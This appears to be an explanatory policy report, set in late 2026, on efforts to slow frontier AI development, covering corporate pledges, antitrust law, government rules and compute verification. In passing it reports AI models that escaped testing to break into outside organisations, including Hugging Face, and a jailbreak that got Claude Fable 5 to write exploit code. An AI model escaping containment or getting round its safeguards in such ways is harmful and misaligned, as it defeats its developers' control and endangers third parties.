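The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out days later, on 28 July. The signers wanted the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and OpenAI wrote that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

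The letter passed 1,200 signers within about a day. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays an early count of 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, those were roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of each workforce. The shares were small, but the signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. SpaceX was notably absent. Meta was divided, and on the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

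Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop, thought the statement far too mild. It opens with the claim that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who fear a bridge will collapse but start by praising the better commute. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security breaches to human extinction. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness because it let people with very different views of the danger sign the same request. The vagueness also makes the signatures weak evidence of how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

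### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei did call for a slower pace, in three steps that companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
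2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Without evaluators, nobody outside a company could check its claim to have slowed down, though evaluators do not themselves slow anything down.

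Amodei writes that the trouble with a pause in 2023 was that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But he thinks time is short, because within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of badly behaved agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

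His argument about 2023 covers only one use of the time. Governments could also have used it to set up testing agencies and work out how to verify a slowdown. Both tasks require much less knowledge of how advanced models behave. The employees were still asking for those tools three years later.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours, but doing so did not commit them to a date or a speed. Hassabis had already called for a body to review models before their launch. Altman went a little further at the end of September and postponed OpenAI's initial public offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

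The companies may also have had commercial reasons to welcome a slower race. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best way to win customers. If so, a slowdown would cost the companies less than it seems, which would make an agreement easier to reach. But a company that slows down to save money may speed up again when funding is easier to get.

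### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The companies promised four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They set no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force.

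| What the companies promised in September | Deadlines they accepted in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
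| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | A first compliance review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with them.

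None of the four layers limits speed. A company could satisfy all of them and train its next model as fast as before, unless its controls failed and its board ordered a delay. The outside auditor may be the most valuable part, because executives might have dismissed warnings from another internal team. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

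Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. If they used those meetings to agree on how fast to develop AI, they could be breaking the law.

### Why rivals may need the government's permission

An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, Americans who agree with competitors to restrict output can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and they settled by promising not to. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million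 for agreeing, with Daimler, not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology.

The car makers' agreements kept harmful products on the road, whereas AI companies would be slowing down to make their products safer. But American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous, which is more or less what AI companies would have to argue.

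The president's support does not remove the legal risk. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of an agreement did not make it lawful. The September accord therefore probably doesn't protect AI companies that agree on how fast to develop AI, although rivals can usually work together on safety standards.

Even a public offer to slow down can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, with inviting its only rival to collude, after Valassis told investors on a conference call the terms on which it would end a price war. An AI company that announced exactly how much it would slow down if a named rival did the same might face a similar complaint.

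How serious the legal problem is depends on who decides. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and that all of them pause if one model fails. It gives four versions:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. This is the safest under competition law, because a company may slow down alone for any reason.
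- Developers agree among themselves to pause. This is the most exposed.
- Developers agree to let one auditor test all their models, and they pause when it finds a failure. This may not be much safer, since courts can treat an agreement made through a go-between like any other.
- A law requires the tests and the pause. The companies would then be obeying the government and would have no need to agree on anything.

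Congress could also exempt a slowdown from competition law. The president already has a narrower power, under the Defense Production Act of 1950, to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Companies that follow such an agreement have a legal defence if someone sues them over it. Amodei seems to have had this kind of help in mind when he wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

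### How fast Anthropic was moving

Competition law does not stop a company from slowing down alone, so the companies' own speed is a fair test of what they say. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, less than eight weeks after Amodei's call to slow down.

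METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure, an index combining scores from many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, or nine or ten of the roughly 12 extra months of progress made in a year.

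For models from all developers, METR found a rate only 1.4 times as high as before. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was.

Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said the details could speed up other developers, and facts that show how fast a company is moving might indeed help its rivals catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without publishing it.

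The acceleration also bears on one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds, which concerns AI roughly doubling the rate of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

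On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier in the autumn. It had held back general release of new frontier models until it improved its safeguards against misuse, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier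 Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The delay concedes ground to rivals, but it is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic were moving at twice its old rate and lost six weeks of progress in a year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52). The actual loss will be less than six weeks, because the company is continuing its smaller experiments and expects them to make up part of the delay.

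Anthropic also set itself a 14-day waiting period after it trains a new frontier model, during which it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. This gives staff time to find problems before they use it to build its successor. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every 60 days, a 60-day wait would always keep its researchers one model behind, while a 14-day wait would do so less than a quarter of the time.

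The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that financial markets make restraint impossible. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought that a six-week delay would make little difference.

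### Looking for a slowdown

No published measurement shows that frontier AI as a whole has slowed since September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and two more models in November. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google also kept updating their models frequently. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's latest tests of public models and added that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

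This does not prove that the promises were empty. METR's study at Anthropic ended in October, before the delay. Companies also release models well after they start to train them, so the autumn's releases mostly reflect earlier decisions. Any effect of postponing the next model should appear in 2027.

Outsiders who see only a company's public models might misjudge its pace. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. Similarly, a company could slow its releases while its unreleased models kept improving as fast as before.

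### The critics and the companies' replies

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July statement, "It is their company. They could just stop." Amodei replies that if Anthropic stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. His reply explains why Anthropic does not stop altogether, but it does not explain why six weeks is the right delay. A company several months ahead of China could wait longer than six weeks without losing that lead, although American rivals might overtake it.

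Karpf grants that Amodei's worry may be genuine, but objects to letting an industry regulate itself when the company calling for restraint is winning the race. A joint slowdown could help the leader stay in front. This objection applies less well to Anthropic's delay, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. OpenAI agrees with Karpf in principle. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, it says that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab or company. This position leaves open how fast OpenAI should go until governments decide.

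Other critics think that large companies want safety rules because small ones could not afford to follow them. An audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but 10% if it were $100 million. According to Lawfare, Amodei's answer is that rules should reduce the burden on companies that are not working at the frontier. This would protect most start-ups, but one that wanted to challenge the leaders would face the full cost as soon as it got close to them.

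Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The idea is that a successful company with good safety practices puts pressure on others to copy them. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, its competitors often take an interest in that practice. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that even the best current practices are badly inadequate, so spreading them doesn't justify the extra speed.

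Both of them want legislation, because voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them, and only for as long as they choose. For example, Amodei says Anthropic's delay will last longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety work by January, but Anthropic itself will decide whether it is satisfied.

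## What governments have required of AI, and whether it is too little or too much

A law can bind a company even if the company is satisfied with its own safety work. In December 2026 the European Union had the most detailed law on frontier AI, and China checked chatbots before public launch. The United States had no federal law on frontier safety, but in June its government had taken a leading model off the market in one evening. None of the three governments limited how fast companies could improve their models.

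### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It mostly regulates particular uses of AI but has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission but does not need its permission to release the model.

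For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual sales, or up to €1.5 billion for a company with sales of €50 billion.

The EU has postponed much of the rest of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready.

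The first cases under the new powers concern incidents inside laboratories. They involve the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Full investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

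Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these attacks. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to attack anyone. However, the Act also requires developers of the largest models to reduce risks from development as well as from use. If the exemption applies, Europe's strictest duties will not cover the stage at which both companies lost control of their agents.

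### American law

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden-era order that made developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety test results. His own order of 2 June 2026 lets companies choose whether to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and it bars mandatory licensing. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the administration's framework for AI was still secret in October.

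States have filled part of the gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for violations. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly involves death, injury or catastrophe, so an AI agent's break-in to another company's computers may not count if it causes no such harm. New York's law, which starts in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 against bias in decisions such as hiring, but postponed its start.

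Trump and many Republicans want federal law to override state AI laws because they think differing state rules will slow American companies in their race with China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Semafor attributes the ban's failure to opposition among Republicans. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission suggested that Colorado's law might expose companies to federal liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

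Some members of Congress have tried to pass federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state AI laws. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would require the largest developers to undergo two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and would suspend state laws on model development for three years. Senate negotiators drafted a stronger bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

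On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a mandatory safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write binding standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each frontier model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

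Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standard must deal with state laws. He also complained of haste, with some justification, since the bill did not yet have a number. We can infer little from his objection about how many senators would vote for such a bill. Earlier in the month, an attempt at unanimous consent for Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act had also failed (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

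### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Congress had never given the president the power to recall an AI model, so in June officials used export controls instead. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens in the United States.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

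Anthropic received the government's letter on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model and gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order took effect immediately and the company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

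Anthropic said the same evening that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on the market, could do what the Amazon report described. On 30 June, it added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension did little for security, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its case.

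On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a selected group. The group comprised more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed, according to DW.

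Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also stops more programming requests that are harmless.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. It had been discussing the model with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI announced that only customers cleared by the government could use the model at first. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were about 20. OpenAI said the model had not reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy, and that the company did not want this arrangement to become permanent.

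The Commerce Department's testing centre ran further tests, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Sources told reporters that Lutnick had warned Altman against a public release without prior approval (Tom's Hardware), but a White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

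Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, calls this an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report critics' fear that a government with no published criteria and no appeal process could favour some companies. The fear is reasonable because earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Nothing published suggests that the June order was a punishment, but without stated criteria outsiders cannot rule it out. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards.

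Both episodes show that a government can slow a release immediately, even without an established procedure. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training new models throughout, so the episodes are not evidence that a government can slow development, although the order must have hampered Anthropic's foreign researchers. A check before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

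A brief delay does little harm and can reveal whether a model is dangerous, if someone uses the time to test it. The government tested both models, but it could also have checked whether older models had the same abilities before it cut off everyone who used Fable, since that comparison took Anthropic only hours. Anthropic itself wants Congress to create a power to block unsafe models, and wants that power to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

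### China's checks before launch

Since August 2023, China has required companies to put any chatbot that could influence public opinion through a security assessment and register it before offering it to the public. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. The assessment is largely about censorship, but it is unusual in limiting refusals as well as requiring them. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones.

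The 2023 rules do not apply to research or to systems the Chinese public cannot use, but this could change. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which would presumably include its development. The same month an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. However, China's cabinet had listed a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, and no official draft followed.

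| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a frontier model's release | The developer assesses risks and notifies the Commission | Voluntary government testing, and published safety plans under state law | Security assessment and registration of public services |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, since August 2026 | Export controls, improvised in June 2026 | Yes, by refusing registration |
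| Testing inside the company | Lawyers disagree | No federal rule | Exempt from the 2023 rules |
| Limit on the pace of improvement | None | None | None |

### What Europe's digital rules have cost

The best evidence that governments over-regulate digital technology concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU began to enforce in May 2018. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and launches fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. But nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, and the researchers estimated that the missing launches would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third.

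This finding does not apply well to frontier AI. Two people building an app may give up when they see the paperwork, but a company spending billions on a model will hire lawyers. The finding is more relevant to the thousands of small firms that build products on top of frontier models, which are also the firms most likely to face the EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses.

Investment also fell after the GDPR. In a 2018 study, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of weekly investment deals in young European technology companies fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average deal size by 39.6%. They looked at only the first few months, when nobody knew how strictly officials would enforce the law, so part of the drop may have been temporary. Regulating AI could still deter investment in a similar way, because the uncertainty is greater.

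Mert Demirer and colleagues studied established companies that rent computing power and found that, two years after the GDPR took effect, the European ones stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American companies. Of the three studies, this is the closest to frontier AI, because it shows that larger companies also cut back when data becomes more expensive to use. Unlike the GDPR, though, a duty to test a model does not make each additional piece of data more expensive. The three studies measure the law's harms but not the value of the privacy that people gained, so they do not show that the harms exceeded the benefits.

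Estimates of the AI Act's costs mostly concern high-risk uses. In 2021 the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, or about 4%. But a study for the Commission found that a firm with no quality-management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That would be a far greater burden for a start-up with one product than for a large company with fifty.

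For frontier developers, delay is likely to matter more than paperwork. If a company finishes a new model every 120 days and each must wait 45 days for a review, as under Warner's bill, customers get every model 45 days late but still get one every 120 days. The review therefore delays releases without slowing development, unless the company cannot use the model for its own research while it waits.

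Europeans have often waited months longer than Americans for new AI products. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch. Apple's AI features came to European iPhones about five months late, and Meta's assistant about a year and a half late. The companies mostly blamed privacy and competition law, and they had an interest in making those laws look harmful. The delays are poor evidence against the AI Act, because its duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Europeans also lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, but because of an American order.

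In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure the effects of a sudden withdrawal. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers halved for two working days and then recovered. With data on more people, they later found that less experienced programmers had briefly done better without ChatGPT, while experienced ones had become less productive at routine tasks. A similar ban would probably do more damage now that AI writes so much software, but Fable's users could at least switch to other models, including Anthropic's older ones.

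### Duties that nobody enforces

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose staff to publish bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers judge whether their software is covered, which also makes violations hard to prove. City officials found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible problems.

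Frontier AI should be easier to police because a regulator has to watch only a handful of developers. But those developers have similar discretion under the AI Act and California's law, since each writes its own safety plan and makes the first judgment about whether an event is serious enough to report.

European regulators have not yet penalised anyone for the summer's attacks. By early December, about five months after OpenAI disclosed its own, the Commission had only asked questions. A careful investigation takes time, and the United States took 51 years to limit lead in petrol, but five months is a long time in AI development. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, five months now bring as much progress as ten months used to.

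Whether the attacks are a sign of under-regulation depends on how burdensome it would have been to prevent them, and the burden looks small. A rule that developers must cut dangerous tests off from the internet, or watch them closely when they need a connection, would slow some research but take nothing away from customers. Outsiders do not know exactly how much damage the agents did. But by the companies' own accounts, their precautions failed, and Amodei thinks a more capable swarm could soon take over much of the internet.

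The evidence of too much regulation and the evidence of too little therefore concern different activities. The costs of Europe's rules fell mainly on small firms and ordinary products, while the dangerous incidents happened in the laboratories of a few rich companies, where the law is weakest or least certain. A government could correct both errors by requiring less of the small firms and more of the laboratories. The EU has partly reduced the burden on small firms by postponing its high-risk rules. Whether it requires more of the laboratories may depend on how it interprets the research exemption.

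### Polls, the midterms and a proposed ban

American policy on AI has already changed a lot. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Thirteen months later, the administration, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, took one of their products off the market.

Public opinion favours more regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In another poll that year, for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. Support may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the institute campaigns for such limits and neither survey asked what people would give up for them besides faster AI development. People who say they want slower AI may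 care more about prices than about AI when they vote.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, judged that AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But candidates backed by the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, those backed by pro-safety groups did well, and *Transformer* thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

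The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The list of precursors is hard to get right, because a short one could let a developer lawfully get very close to superintelligence, while a long one could ban useful systems that are nowhere near it. Banning those systems would clearly be over-regulation unless they were much more dangerous than they now appear.

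In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Amodei wants only to limit the speed of such research. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so legislators drafting a ban would have to decide where ordinary programming help ends and forbidden research begins.

A disaster could settle these arguments faster than an election. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said in September that if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the vote, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Frightened legislators might then pass a much broader measure than the 45-day review that Cruz stopped.

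## What an agreement between rival states would need

Even a sweeping American law would not bind companies in China. Both countries would have to agree to slow down, and each would need a way to check that the other is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this need is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. An inspection thorough enough to prove a country is complying may also show its rival how to defeat it.

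One example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when it had to admit United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons. American intelligence agencies used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. Even an Iraqi government with no banned weapons would have had a reason to keep inspectors out.

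An agreement is possible only if a country can reveal enough to satisfy the other side and still be safe. This may be hard with AI because, unlike someone counting missiles, an inspector who reads the code for training a model may come away with the idea that makes it better than its rivals.

### What inspectors could check

Computing power is the easiest thing to check because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it to matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as usable now, although it takes a lot of staff and cannot run continuously. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that governments could check what data centres do within a few years if they paid for the necessary equipment. *How to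 Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, one of which lists about a hundred measures.

Inspectors would want to know whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an old one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to find out without letting them read the owner's code:

1. Devices on the network cables record what the chips receive and send. The owner commits to these records in a form that nobody can alter later.
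2. Inspectors pick some of the records at random.
3. A computer with no outside connection examines the chosen records, repeating the work if necessary, and reports only whether the owner followed the rules.

A small sample can be enough to detect violations. If 1% of the recorded work broke the rules, a random sample of 300 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation.

This also eases the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Lawfare explains that both countries can read the inspection program before it runs and confirm that it passes on only the answer, whereas a human inspector would remember whatever else they saw. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a version of this.

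But these methods work only on chips that a country has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, but explicitly does not cover undeclared chips. Governments would have to use sales records, spies and informers to look for those.

### Why new algorithms are hard to check

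AI also improves when researchers find better algorithms, and that work can take very little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that size. Large experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a big one.

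Watching the researchers may be easier. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

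Relying on informants to expose secret projects becomes less effective as AI takes over the research, because such a project would then need chips but very few people. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem.

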